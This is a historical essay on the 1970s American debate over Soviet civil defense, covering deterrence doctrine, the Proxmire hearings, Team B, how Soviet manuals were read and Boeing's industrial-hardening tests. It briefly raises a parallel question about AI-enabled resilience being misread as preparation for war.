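# The American alarm over Soviet civil defense in the 1970s, and whether AI-enabled resilience could be misread in the same way

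## Why protecting civilians could look like preparing for nuclear war

Civil defense uses measures such as shelters, evacuation and training to reduce deaths and damage from an attack without stopping the weapons themselves. The Soviet Union had a substantial civil defense program from the end of the Second World War. In the mid-1970s, some American officials, scholars and engineers concluded from this program that Moscow was preparing to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. Other Americans considered the same program a costly precaution of doubtful value.

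The quarrel bears on the newer question of whether a rival could take AI-enabled biodefense, better-protected infrastructure or general readiness for disasters as preparation for war. The Soviet case is much better documented, with hearings, blast tests, intelligence studies, memoirs and archives, while the evidence about AI is indirect.

### How retaliation makes shelters suspect

From the 1960s, American strategy rested on a threat to strike back. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave the standard definition of this strategy, called assured destruction, in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). It meant being able to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing its surprise first strike. He added that planners had to assume the "worst plausible case" about the enemy's forces and intentions.

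McNamara had addressed how much damage would be unacceptable a few years earlier, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He admitted that nobody could say precisely, but proposed the loss of a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry.

The second goal in the same memorandum is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm a country would suffer in a nuclear war, either by defending itself or by destroying enemy weapons first. McNamara pictured offensive missiles and civilian shelters both serving this goal, at different stages of an attack. American missiles would hit some Soviet bombers and missiles before they left the ground, interceptors would shoot down others on the way, and fallout shelters, which only shield people from radioactive dust, would save lives when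 the rest got through.

Strategists call the missile's part of that job counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* finds an early form of it in McNamara's "no cities" speech of 1962, an idea the Kennedy administration soon judged untenable. It came back in March 1974, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger argued before a Senate subcommittee for the option of limited strikes on military targets. *Limited Nuclear War* (Drell and von Hippel, 1976) points out that Pentagon officials wanted a bigger American civil defense program to go with it, to make the threat of limited nuclear war more believable. Americans could therefore get the idea that shelters belong with a war-fighting strategy from their own defense department, not only from Soviet books.

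The combination of accurate missiles and civil defense worried people because each reduces the deaths from retaliation, and their effects multiply. Suppose that deaths rise in proportion to the number of warheads that arrive. If a first strike destroys half of the victim's warheads, and evacuation halves the deaths that each remaining warhead would cause, then retaliation kills a quarter of the people it would otherwise have killed. Either measure alone would only halve the deaths. A country with accurate missiles and good shelters might come to think it could bear the retaliation, so a country that relies on the threat of retaliation has reason to watch for both.

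The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984), a brief in favor of shelters from a conservative research institute, describes, and opposes, the argument that only a government that meant to start a war would take such trouble to reduce its own vulnerability. According to the same argument, each side in a crisis would also feel pressed to fire before the other had finished its preparations. The first claim is too hasty, because a government that expects to be attacked has just as good a reason to build shelters.

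Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" when steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. McNamara saw this in the missile forces, writing in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that each side seemed to see in the other's arsenal the means to strike first. In the earlier memorandum, he had applied the same reasoning to protecting people, warning that if the United States tried to save 80 percent or more of its population, Moscow might see a threat to its own ability to retaliate. It might then build more missiles, at less cost than the American defenses. A decade later, Americans had the same worry about Soviet efforts to protect civilians.

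The two governments dealt with part of this problem in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In Article I, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side agreed not to deploy missile defenses covering its national territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), they did so because both understood that a defensive system gives the adversary an incentive to build enough offensive weapons to overwhelm it. The treaty did not limit shelters, evacuation plans or civil defense training. Anyone who thought missile defense undermined deterrence by protecting people could now ask why the Soviet Union should remain free to protect its people by other means.

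### Two unequal programs

Soviet civil defense was a nationwide organization under military control, and its chief, General A. T. Altunin, was a deputy minister of defense. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) estimated that it had more than 100,000 full-time staff. Major Thad Wolfe of the U.S. Air Force noted in *Air University Review* (1979) that it ranked as a separate force alongside the other branches of the Soviet military and had its own three-year school for officer candidates. Civil defense training was compulsory. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described an evacuation plan that assigned each city dweller a place on a collective farm and gave each farmer a list of the people he was to take in.

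The American program had shrunk to very little. The Heritage Foundation reports that Washington spent almost $750 million on it in 1962, in 1983 dollars, but less than $100 million a year by the late 1970s. Wolfe gives the Pentagon's requests as $87 million for fiscal 1976 and $71 million for fiscal 1977, and Soviet spending as the equivalent of more than $1 billion a year. Three federal agencies shared the work. Through 1971 the government had marked about 118,000 buildings as shelters, but the survival supplies it bought for them in the early 1960s had since expired. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense," though it acknowledged that the country had plenty of basements, highways and food.

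This contrast in effort was real, and hardly anyone disputed it. What it meant was another matter.

### The people who raised the alarm

Five names recur in the American alarm over Soviet civil defense. Leon Gouré of the University of Miami read the Soviet manuals and published *War Survival in Soviet Strategy* in 1976. T. K. Jones, a manager at the Boeing Aerospace Company, had spent three years in the Pentagon supporting the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with Moscow. Major General George Keegan was the Air Force's chief of intelligence until he retired on January 1, 1977, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Major General George J. Keegan Jr*. He set up Project Red Fortress to gather everything the services could find on Soviet civil defense, and George Bush, then director of the CIA, thanked him for it in his *Letter to Major General George J. Keegan, Jr. USAF* (1976). Richard Pipes,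 a Harvard historian, led Team B, the panel of outside critics that reviewed the CIA's estimates in 1976. He saw in Altunin's organization "a kind of shadow government" for running the country during and after a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, a former secretary of the Navy and deputy secretary of defense who had helped to negotiate SALT, supplied much of the strategic argument.

The main dates run as follows.

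- 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union sign the ABM Treaty, which enters into force on October 3, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.
- 1974: Schlesinger makes his case for limited counterforce strikes. The two governments cut the number of missile-defense sites that each may have from two to one.
- 1976: Nitze's article on the strategic balance appears in *Foreign Affairs* in January. Keegan starts Red Fortress in April, and a congressional committee opens a review of civil preparedness the same month. Jones testifies in November.
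- 1978: The CIA publishes its study, which found a serious program but doubted that it would embolden Soviet leaders. President Carter signs Presidential Directive 41, which makes civil defense part of the strategic balance and calls for $2 billion over seven years.
- 1982: President Reagan signs a directive for a larger program, at $4.2 billion over seven years.
- 1985: Congress provides about $190 million, some 80 cents per American, where Reagan's plan had foreseen $355 million.

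### A "civil defense gap" reaches Congress

On April 28, 1976, Senator William Proxmire opened what he described as the first congressional review of civil preparedness in over two decades. The Joint Committee on Defense Production published the record as *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). Proxmire had heard "increasing rumors of a civil defense gap," and he read a passage from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's annual report about an "asymmetry" in civil defense that affected the credibility of the American deterrent. Proxmire said that to a non-expert, "asymmetry" sounded like a fancy word for a gap, and that the country had spent a lot of money closing gaps that turned out not to exist. The week before, his committee had published the Gaither Report of 1957, a once-secret study that he blamed for inventing the first "missile gap."

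He also raised serious questions, starting with why Soviet civil defense suddenly seemed so significant when it was decades old. He asked whether Moscow had increased its effort, or whether the program looked worrying only because the United States had begun to plan for limited nuclear war. He also asked whether the program came from a willingness to wage such a war or from a fear that American strength made one unavoidable. Finally, he asked why, if the Soviets were ahead, the administration wanted to cut its own civil defense budget by what amounted to a quarter.

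Nitze answered that the Soviet Union could use unprotected Americans as hostages to deter retaliation. If Soviet missiles struck American silos and bomber bases but spared the cities, the president would still have enough submarines and surviving bombers to devastate the Soviet Union. But if he used them, Moscow, having already evacuated its own people, could strike American cities whose residents had nowhere to go. He might therefore decide not to retaliate. Nitze thought an American civil defense program was the cheapest remedy but judged it politically impossible for the time being.

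The argument depends on how many weapons the president would have left. Drell and von Hippel calculated later that year that even the most comprehensive attack the Pentagon had considered would leave the United States with massive retaliatory power, enough to make such a strike look pointless to Moscow. Their calculation answers the claim that the Soviets could disarm the United States, but it doesn't quite answer Nitze, who was asking whether a president would dare to use the remaining weapons.

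Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who directed the Hudson Institute, moved the discussion from physics to psychology. He imagined a long confrontation in which each side tries to persuade the other to be the reasonable one. If Americans believed that the Soviets had confidence in their defenses, he told Proxmire, "we are going to back down, whether or not their confidence is justified." A mistaken belief could start a war as surely as a correct one. Kahn also defended officials who had worried about earlier gaps, arguing that waiting for certainty can mean acting too late. That is a reasonable defense of hedging, but it can also make a habit of worst-case reading, which means planning on the most threatening interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

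### The four-step argument

The hearing rested on a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own support: that the program was large, that it would work, that Soviet leaders believed it would work, and that this belief made them readier for war.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The program is large | Shelters, staff and supplies exist in quantity, outside the manuals as well as in them | Satellite photographs, staff counts, budgets, reports from residents |
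| It would work | People get out or get under cover in time, fallout protection holds, factories restart, and the United States does not adjust its aim to compensate | Blast tests, casualty models, evacuation exercises |
| Soviet leaders believe it would work | The men who would decide on war trust the program, and not just the officers who run it | Internal documents, private remarks, later testimony; published manuals only weakly |
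| That belief makes them readier for war | Confident leaders run risks that they would otherwise refuse | Conduct in crises, war plans, archives |

Jones made the full argument to Proxmire's committee on November 17, 1976, in testimony printed in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). To show the size of the Soviet program, he cited published Soviet plans and the spacing of new factories. To show that it would work, he cited Boeing's trials, in which engineers buried machinery and set off explosives nearby. He estimated that Soviet industry could recover in two to four years, compared with about twelve for American industry. He inferred what the Soviets believed from their writings, which in his reading had no equivalent of assured destruction. He concluded that the balance of terror now favored Moscow and that the Soviets had "effectively circumvented"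 the protection the ABM Treaty was supposed to give.

Jones and Kahn both held that Soviet leaders' belief in their civil defense mattered even if it was mistaken. This made the argument hard to refute, because a critic who showed that the shelters would fail had not shown that Soviet leaders expected them to fail. But the evidence about what those leaders thought was the thinnest of all. Wolfe states flatly that they believed their program had eroded America's power of assured destruction, then concedes that the motive for it may not be clear "even to the Soviet leaders." He also lists motives that Proxmire's committee had considered, all of them compatible with a large program. Some were menacing, such as gaining leverage in a crisis. Others, such as institutional momentum, internal discipline or a concession to generals who had supported arms control, had little to do with any plan for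 war.

The last claim was the weakest, and Boeing's own report partly undermined it. The company's analysts wrote that even very effective civil defenses were unlikely to change the Soviet aim of avoiding war, especially nuclear war. They feared that the Soviet Union would be bolder in future confrontations, and Jones told the committee that the most likely result was a series of damaging American concessions. That claim about bargaining is much more modest than the claim that Moscow was getting ready to attack.

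The disagreement inside the government was much the same. A September 1976 memorandum released with Bush's letter describes the intelligence agencies' first detailed survey of Soviet civil defense since 1970. The agencies agreed on the known facts, on how much they did not know, and on tentative conclusions about how well the program might work. But the Army, Navy and Air Force planned to add much stronger language about the program's effect on the strategic balance.

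## What Soviet manuals and military writings showed

American intelligence agencies could photograph Soviet factories, but they could not directly observe what Soviet leaders expected from civil defense. To judge that, the people who raised the alarm relied on Soviet training manuals, speeches, books by marshals and a few secret articles. An analyst who inferred the Politburo's intentions from such a text had to assume that the writer meant what he wrote, that the country's leaders agreed with him, and that they would act on those views when they had to decide.

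How safe those assumptions were depended on the intended reader. Someone writing a public manual has to persuade people that the training is worth their time, so he is unlikely to dwell on the chance that the shelter fails. An officer writing secretly for other officers has less reason to reassure them, though he may well want a larger budget.

### A marshal's secret article

The most revealing text was a 1965 article by Marshal Vasilii Chuikov, who ran Soviet civil defense from 1961 to 1972. He wrote it for the secret edition of *Military Thought*, a journal of the Soviet Ministry of Defense. American intelligence obtained a copy, and the CIA's translation, *Military Thought (USSR): Civil Defense in a Missile/Nuclear War* (1976), went to the heads of the intelligence agencies in June 1976, when the alarm was well under way.

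Some of Chuikov's statements resembled the claims of Americans alarmed by Soviet civil defense. He asked what an army would gain by advancing into areas devastated by nuclear weapons if its own country lay in ruins, and answered that victory in a nuclear war required the survival of the state. He argued that the side that best preserved its productive forces, above all its people, would win, and that civil defense was therefore becoming "a factor of strategic significance."

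The rest of the article is much gloomier. Chuikov expected the first nuclear strikes to kill hundreds of millions of people unless governments took precautions. He doubted that missile and air defenses would ever protect the country completely, and the Soviet Union could not afford adequate shelters for everyone. He noted that a one-megaton warhead could dig a crater 55 meters deep and 350 meters across, and that even a shelter some distance away would have to be very strong.

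Chuikov proposed to evacuate the cities instead, in two stages. While the government still hoped to avoid war, it would move out children, students and people unable to work. Once it judged war unavoidable, it would also disperse the staff of closed workplaces and the off-duty shifts of factories that kept running. Only the shift at work would stay in the city, so a limited number of shelters would be enough. Around the largest cities, off-duty workers would live 40 to 100 kilometers out, far enough for some safety and near enough to commute. Everyone else would go farther. A January 1965 exercise in the Sverdlovsk region tested a plan that allowed 47 hours to clear the city. Chuikov said the plan needed that long because it used the railways poorly.

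Some of Chuikov's colleagues had objected that the enemy would notice an evacuation and might attack at once. He replied that the authorities should disguise it as an exercise, and pointed out that about a million and a half people left Moscow in hot summers without attracting much attention. An American reader had good reason to be alarmed by this, since a government planning a first strike would want the same disguise. But Chuikov was worried that the enemy would shoot first, and he had in mind an evacuation during a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, while both governments were still trying to resolve it. His plan suits a country that fears attack as well as one that intends to attack. The disguise would also have created a small security dilemma, because an enemy who saw through it would have taken it as proof of hostile intent.

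Chuikov was also lobbying. He complained that a 1964 book on nuclear strategy, edited by Marshal Malinovskii, covered only the armed forces, and he called the work done so far only a beginning. To show what was needed, he cited McNamara on the lives that civil defense could save, tabulated the civil defense budgets of four Western countries, and reported that the United States expected to spend about $3.5 billion by 1970. The American program declined instead. The head of Soviet civil defense had treated American plans as a forecast of what the United States would do, and some Americans later treated his plans the same way.

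### Gouré and the manuals

Leon Gouré linked Soviet civil defense to a strategy for winning a war long before the alarm of the 1970s. Gouré (1963) argued in *The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy*, a RAND Corporation study, that the Soviet military took the possibility of a drawn-out nuclear war seriously enough to justify considerable spending on civil defense. In his account, the program would let the country survive and try to gain nuclear superiority during the war. In his 1976 book, *War Survival in Soviet Strategy*, he applied the same reading to a much larger collection of Soviet publications.

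A later report for the Pentagon's civil defense agency, *Shelters in Soviet War Survival Strategy* (Gouré, 1978), illustrates the method. Gouré began with a remark by Lenin that Soviet officials liked to repeat, that if the worker survives, "we will save and rebuild everything." He then quoted General Altunin, Chuikov's successor, who wrote in 1973 that preparing the home front had become one of the decisive factors in the state's ability to function in wartime and, ultimately, to attain victory. Finally, he cited the defense minister, Marshal Grechko, who wrote in 1975 that no country could wage war without a reliable home front. Gouré concluded that Soviet doctrine considered civil defense critical to surviving and winning a nuclear war.

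Both men were senior, and Grechko sat on the Politburo, so his statement can't be dismissed as a minor official exaggerating his department's importance. But he and Altunin were describing what victory would require if war came, and neither promised in these passages that the Soviet Union would achieve it. The Lenin quotation is even weaker evidence of nuclear strategy, because Lenin died two decades before anyone built an atomic bomb and Chuikov had already used the quotation for the same purpose in 1965.

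Raymond Garthoff, an American specialist on Soviet military thought, made much the same complaint about the 1976 book, *War Survival in Soviet Strategy*. In his review, he welcomed Gouré's survey of the Soviet literature but found the book's main thesis unconvincing (Garthoff, 1977). Gouré had written that, according to Soviet doctrine, a preemptive strike, active defenses and civil defense together would assure the country's survival. He supported this with a statement by Altunin, who had spoken only of an "objective" for the armed forces and of weakening the enemy's blows as much as possible. Garthoff objected that stating an aim is different from confidently predicting that it will be met. He also noted Gouré's concessions that nobody could say how well the program would perform in war, that the Soviets had never held an evacuation exercise for a whole city, and that ordinary people showed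 signs of skepticism.

Garthoff suggested some of the same peaceful motives that Proxmire's committee had considered, and added the possibility of war with China. He also said that Gouré's own estimate of the cost, about $4 per person per year, was slightly less than Sweden and West Germany spent. In his view, Gouré had started from the assumption that Moscow was bent on world domination. Gouré's conclusions depended mostly on that assumption, since the same manuals look quite ordinary to a reader who doesn't share it.

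Doubts about this kind of evidence went back to Gouré's early findings. Time's *Shelters on the Other Side*, a report on those findings, observed that his case rested mostly on a large volume of pamphlets, charts and decrees. It also repeated a Soviet newspaper's complaints about trainees who sat near the exit looking bored, or told their instructors that there was nowhere to hide from an atomic explosion. In *Themes in Soviet Civil Defense Propaganda* (1980), Major John Banks of the U.S. Army studied the texts as "moral-political preparation," meaning an effort to keep the population loyal and steady in wartime. If that was part of their purpose, their optimism is poor evidence of what the men who commissioned them privately thought.

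One manual from 1969 did claim that the program would work, stating that civil defense could hold losses to between 5 and 8 percent of the urban population. Gouré's critics could attribute this estimate to a training manual's optimism, but they could not say that the Soviets had never claimed success.

The quotations also reached people who would never read a Soviet manual. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly used a remark by Grechko about victory in her column *Civil Defense*. She suggested that if the Soviet manual became a best-seller in the United States, Americans might give up "the false myth of mutual assured destruction."

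### How Team B built its case

Team B was the most influential attempt to infer Soviet intentions from Soviet doctrine. It grew out of a complaint by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who believed that the government's National Intelligence Estimates understated Soviet progress. William Colby, then director of the CIA, put the board off in 1975. His successor, George Bush, agreed the next year to let outsiders examine the evidence behind the annual estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Two panels examined air defense and missile accuracy. The third, led by Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is the one usually called Team B.

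In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel described its mandate as determining "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates allowed. The organizers had deliberately picked members who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than most intelligence analysts did. The members had at most twelve weeks, and they admitted that this was too short and that their report had flaws as a result. They belonged to a fairly small circle. General Keegan briefed them, and their advisory panel included Paul Nitze and Foy Kohler, a former ambassador who had written the foreword to Gouré's book.

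Team B began by arguing that satellites and listening devices had given the agencies a great deal of information about Soviet weapons but very little about Soviet purposes. Analysts who avoided the question of purpose still needed an answer, and according to Team B they unconsciously relied on their own assumptions. Americans thought nuclear war would be mutual suicide, so they supposed that Soviet leaders thought so too. This is mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as one's own side does, and Team B called it perhaps the gravest single cause of past errors.

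Civil defense was one of Team B's better examples. Between 1966 and 1974, the summaries of the estimates on Soviet defenses, the only part that most policymakers read, did not mention the subject. In 1974 they included one reassuring sentence stating that Soviet civil defense could not prevent massive casualties and economic breakdown. Team B knew of no serious study behind that sentence. It also noticed that the estimators had attributed to Soviet officials the doubts common among American civil defense officials, who worried that the public was apathetic and that civil defense was basically infeasible.

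In place of these assumptions, Team B proposed taking Soviet leaders at their word when they addressed their own people. It argued that an authoritarian leader's pronouncements serve as instructions, so a leader who told his officials one thing while meaning another would disorganize his own administration. Conciliatory remarks to Westerners, in its view, were meant to influence foreign opinion. A Hoover Institution reading guide similarly defends preferring the Soviet military's professional literature, most of it classified, to what Soviet spokesmen told Americans about strategy.

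This rule makes some sense, and it is a good reason to take Chuikov's secret article seriously, but it admits threatening statements as evidence and discounts most of the reassuring ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, said several times that nuclear war would be "unwinnable" and "madness," according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, and in 1982 he pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Under Team B's rule, neither would have counted for much. The panel treated Soviet conduct in a similar way. It granted that Moscow had backed away from confrontations with the United States, sometimes with humiliating results, but it attributed this to military weakness and expected it to end as the Soviet Union grew stronger, so Soviet caution could not count as evidence against the panel's thesis.

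According to Team B, Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged a debate on whether nuclear weapons had made general war useless as an instrument of policy. He had also declared that war with the capitalist states was no longer inevitable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*. By Team B's account, the traditionalists won the argument in the 1960s. They followed Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who described war as a continuation of politics, and treated the idea of mutual suicide as heresy. But the panel wrote that the Soviets still wanted to avoid a general nuclear war if at all possible.

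Finally, the panel looked for Soviet programs that matched the doctrine. It wrote that the civil defense effort had intensified after September 1971, when the Ministry of Defense took direct charge, and that its goal was to keep deaths in a nuclear exchange below 10 million. In support, it cited the 1969 manual's figure for urban losses and said that analyses by the U.S. Strategic Air Command showed it was feasible. The panel also thought the timing significant, because Moscow could by then foresee a treaty limiting missile defenses, where the Americans had better technology. It thought Moscow could expect to win a contest in civil defense, where a disciplined population and central control would help. Team B called the effort "an unmistakable clue" to Soviet thinking about nuclear war.

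Team B drew a similar inference in its section on military hardening. American intelligence had identified more than 700 sites that the Soviets had reinforced against nuclear attack, about half of them for the high command and other major headquarters. Some could withstand a blast pressure of 1,000 pounds per square inch. To Team B, this was clear evidence that Moscow wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war and did not accept mutual deterrence.

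That inference is the weakest in the report. A government that relies entirely on retaliation also needs command posts that survive a first strike, or nobody will be left to order the retaliation. We would therefore expect hardened headquarters under either doctrine. Civil defense is somewhat better evidence, because a country can threaten retaliation without protecting its civilians. Still, a government may try to protect them in case deterrence fails, even if it doesn't expect to win.

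The panel was also inconsistent about how much it claimed to know. In its introduction it said it was not trying to judge the Soviets' chances of success, and in the civil defense section it noted that nobody in the American government had made a concerted study of the program. Yet in the same section it wrote that, if current efforts continued, there was no reason to think the Soviets would fail to keep their casualties to an acceptable level.

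Team B's main conclusion was that the Kremlin "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won." In Team B's view, Moscow gave high priority to this ability and might feel it was within reach. If Moscow fell short, it would at least seek an advantage large enough to leave it less deterred than Washington from using nuclear weapons first as a last resort. Team B thought a near-term threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

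### The official estimate and Pipes's article

The government's own estimate for 1976 partly supported this view and exposed a split among agencies that had all seen the same satellite photographs and translations. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services saw Soviet aims as more threatening than the main text described. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, by contrast, refused to call what Moscow was seeking "war-winning".

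Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican who sympathized with Team B, thought the estimate still avoided the issue. In separate views attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), he wrote that the estimate's drafters acknowledged that the Soviets thought in terms of winning wars, but still measured both sides' forces by the standards of assured destruction. Wallop considered this senseless if the Soviet Union had built its forces for another purpose. He credited the newer estimates with printing dissenting views alongside the main text rather than only in footnotes, as earlier ones had.

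Pipes took the case to the public in July 1977 with a *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear ..." He wrote that Soviet doctrine held that the country with the better preparation and superior strategy "could win and emerge a viable society." The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* quotes that phrase alongside Soviet officers' later recollections, which fit poorly with it. In October he told a Harvard audience that the Soviets would be ahead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982. According to the student newspaper's report, *U.S. Defense* (Gadecki 1977), he added that most members of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the theory of mutual destruction.

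The article's title presents what doctrine calls for as what "the Soviet Union thinks," as if the General Staff, the Politburo and the writers of manuals all held the same view. Team B had been more cautious, writing "seems to have concluded."

Garthoff had asked whether the texts proved that Soviet leaders believed in their civil defense program. Fred Kaplan instead disputed that the program gave Moscow any real strategic advantage, in a two-part 1978 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called "The Soviet Civil Defense Myth." John Weinstein of the Army War College also doubted that the program would work (Weinstein 1983, in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*). Kaplan's and Weinstein's objections concern how the program would perform, so they don't address Jones's and Kahn's point about mistaken Soviet beliefs.

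### Two reviews of Team B, and Pipes's defense

The intelligence community's own staff reviewed Team B's report within weeks. In their draft, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), they wrote that Team B's alternative view "is asserted, not documented." They also rejected the charge that estimators had shaded their judgments to suit policy, and attributed the low forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1960s to reasonable assumptions that turned out to be wrong.

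But after reviewing the estimates since 1960, the reviewers upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Analysts had believed that Moscow was committed to assured destruction and so would accept rough parity in missiles. A later look at Soviet writings available at the time showed that the Soviets had considered assured destruction under Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers found that mirror-imaging had also affected, "to a degree," the assessments of Soviet civil defense. They added that none of this made Team B's account of Soviet objectives correct. That judgment seems about right, because Team B had found a real fault in how the agencies reasoned but still lacked evidence about Soviet aims.

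In February 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of asking outsiders to criticize the estimates and praised the two technical panels. But it found that the panel on objectives had drawn its members from one end of the range of opinion, which predetermined the result. It also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee denied press reports that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees."

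Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart thought the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. He accepted that worst-case analysis has its uses, but wanted the president to receive a judgment of what was likely as well as a list of possibilities. Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that a panel set up to find out why the official view has failed should consist of people who doubt it. He suggested that a similar panel in 1962 would have needed skeptics of the missile gap. Wallop objected that the committee had examined procedure and declined to decide who was right about the Soviet Union, even though an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

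Pipes (1986) pressed the same objection eight years later in "Team B," an article for *Commentary*. He complained that politicians, journalists and scientists had asked about the panel's motives and never about its findings. A patient who receives a grim diagnosis, he wrote, may question the doctor's judgment but would hardly accuse him of ill will. He denied that the advisory board had chosen his colleagues, saying that he had chosen them himself with Bush's approval. He also thought it improper that a recently retired CIA employee had drafted the Senate report. And he claimed that the panel had changed how the agency worked, since its analysts stopped mirror-imaging in the years that followed.

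Pipes was right that bad motives do not make a finding false. But he said everyone had avoided the question of whether Moscow was "really seeking nuclear superiority." The claim that it was is narrower than the one in his 1977 title, and easier to defend. A government can want more weapons than its rival for prestige, bargaining power or insurance without thinking it could win a nuclear war. He also protested that critics had confused Soviet ambitions with a plan for imminent attack, which Team B had never alleged.

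Pipes's reading of the texts was part of a larger view of the Soviet Union. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), he said that the theme of everything he had written on the country was its striving for global hegemony. Garthoff had found that Gouré's book assumed something similar. The assumption might have been correct, but readers who started from it could not then cite the civil defense manuals as independent proof of it.

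Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy recently reprinted excerpts from the team's report as *Intelligence Report of Team B*, and its introduction says that American analysts still assume that their adversaries think as they do.

### Preparing to fight and hoping to deter

The quarrel over Team B rested on a disagreement about whether the Soviets accepted deterrence at all. John G. Hines later wrote a thesis on the subject, which opens with two opposing answers. Garthoff held that from 1963 until 1987 deterrence was "a crucial element of Soviet State and military policy." John Dziak held, in effect, that the Soviets left deterrence to diplomats and propagandists while their strategists concentrated on fighting wars.

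The two positions are closer than they look, because deterrence and assured destruction are different. A government can hope to prevent war by threatening retaliation and still refuse to leave its own people exposed. Fritz Ermarth, one of the experts who had briefed Team B, described Soviet strategy in roughly these terms in the CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*. The Soviets strove to be able to survive and in some meaningful way defeat the main enemy if deterrence failed, and they expected this effort to help prevent war. According to the CIA's public study of 1978, Soviet leaders hoped that building up civil defense along with their other forces would convince potential enemies that they could not win a war against the Soviet Union. Team B itself had written that Soviet planners treated deterrence as a by-product of being ready to fight. On this reading, the Soviets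 could write of victory in their manuals and still strongly wish to avoid war.

Pipes unintentionally supplied an American parallel. He opened his 1986 article with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's statement four years earlier that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved to be impeached. Pipes welcomed this as a sign that Washington was abandoning mutual assured destruction. But defense ministers talk this way as part of the job. Few Americans would have taken Weinberger's remark as proof that President Reagan was ready to start a nuclear war, and Grechko's remarks about victory deserve the same caution.

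Soviet military writing is good evidence of what officers were supposed to prepare for. Chuikov wanted plans for evacuating the cities by rail, wanted them tested, and reported on a test. Such writing is much weaker evidence of how far the Politburo would have relied on those plans in a crisis. Officers also did not put everything they feared into doctrine. Vitalii Tsygichko, formerly of the General Staff, later recalled that Soviet military analysts had discussed something like a nuclear winter years before American scientists did. The Office of Technology Assessment had access to the same public literature as Gouré, and in the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, it wrote that "it is not known how Soviet leaders evaluate the effectiveness of their civil defense."

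## What blast tests and casualty models showed

Americans could try to work out for themselves whether Soviet civil defense would work, whatever Soviet leaders thought of it. Engineers could bury a machine beside an explosion and see if it still ran. Nobody could test a country's survival that way, so analysts calculated it. Their estimates for a Soviet Union that had already evacuated its cities ranged from about 5 million to 85 million dead. Most of that range seems to have come from their assumptions about warning, digging and American targeting, and relatively little from the physics of the weapons.

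### Burying a machine shop

In 1975 Boeing began testing the Soviet manuals' advice on industrial hardening, or protecting factories and machines against blast, fire and debris so that production can resume. It gave its facilities director, John Potter, the manuals and a book by A. A. Gromov, who ran a ball-bearing plant in Moscow. Boeing asked Potter to follow their instructions at its machine shop in Auburn, Washington. Congress printed the full report along with Jones's testimony.

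Engineers measure blast as overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric levels, in pounds per square inch (psi). According to Boeing's figures, a typical industrial building suffers significant damage at 2 to 5 psi and collapses completely at about 10. *Industrial equipment survival/recovery feasibility program during event DICE THROW*, the final report on the largest of the tests, gives similar thresholds for an unprotected machine, with "moderate" damage at about 5 psi and "severe" at about 10.

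Potter's team first considered steel canopies to keep the falling roof off the machines, but these became too heavy and expensive at higher pressures. The team then decided to "think Russian" and used the cheapest method in the Soviet books, packing each machine in earth or sandbags, which also kept fire out. The engineers expected the packing to work up to about 80 psi, where ground movement starts to break even massive machines.

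To protect machines at pressures above 80 psi, the engineers put a crushable layer of plastic foam or metal shavings between the machine and the soil. Soil supported from below forms a natural arch that carries the load around the hollow where the machine sits, as it does over a highway culvert. In the first trials, the engineers buried a shoebox and drove the wheel of a pickup truck onto the mound, which dented the box but did not flatten it. They also left a precision grinding machine underground through six weeks of rain and found only slight, repairable damage.

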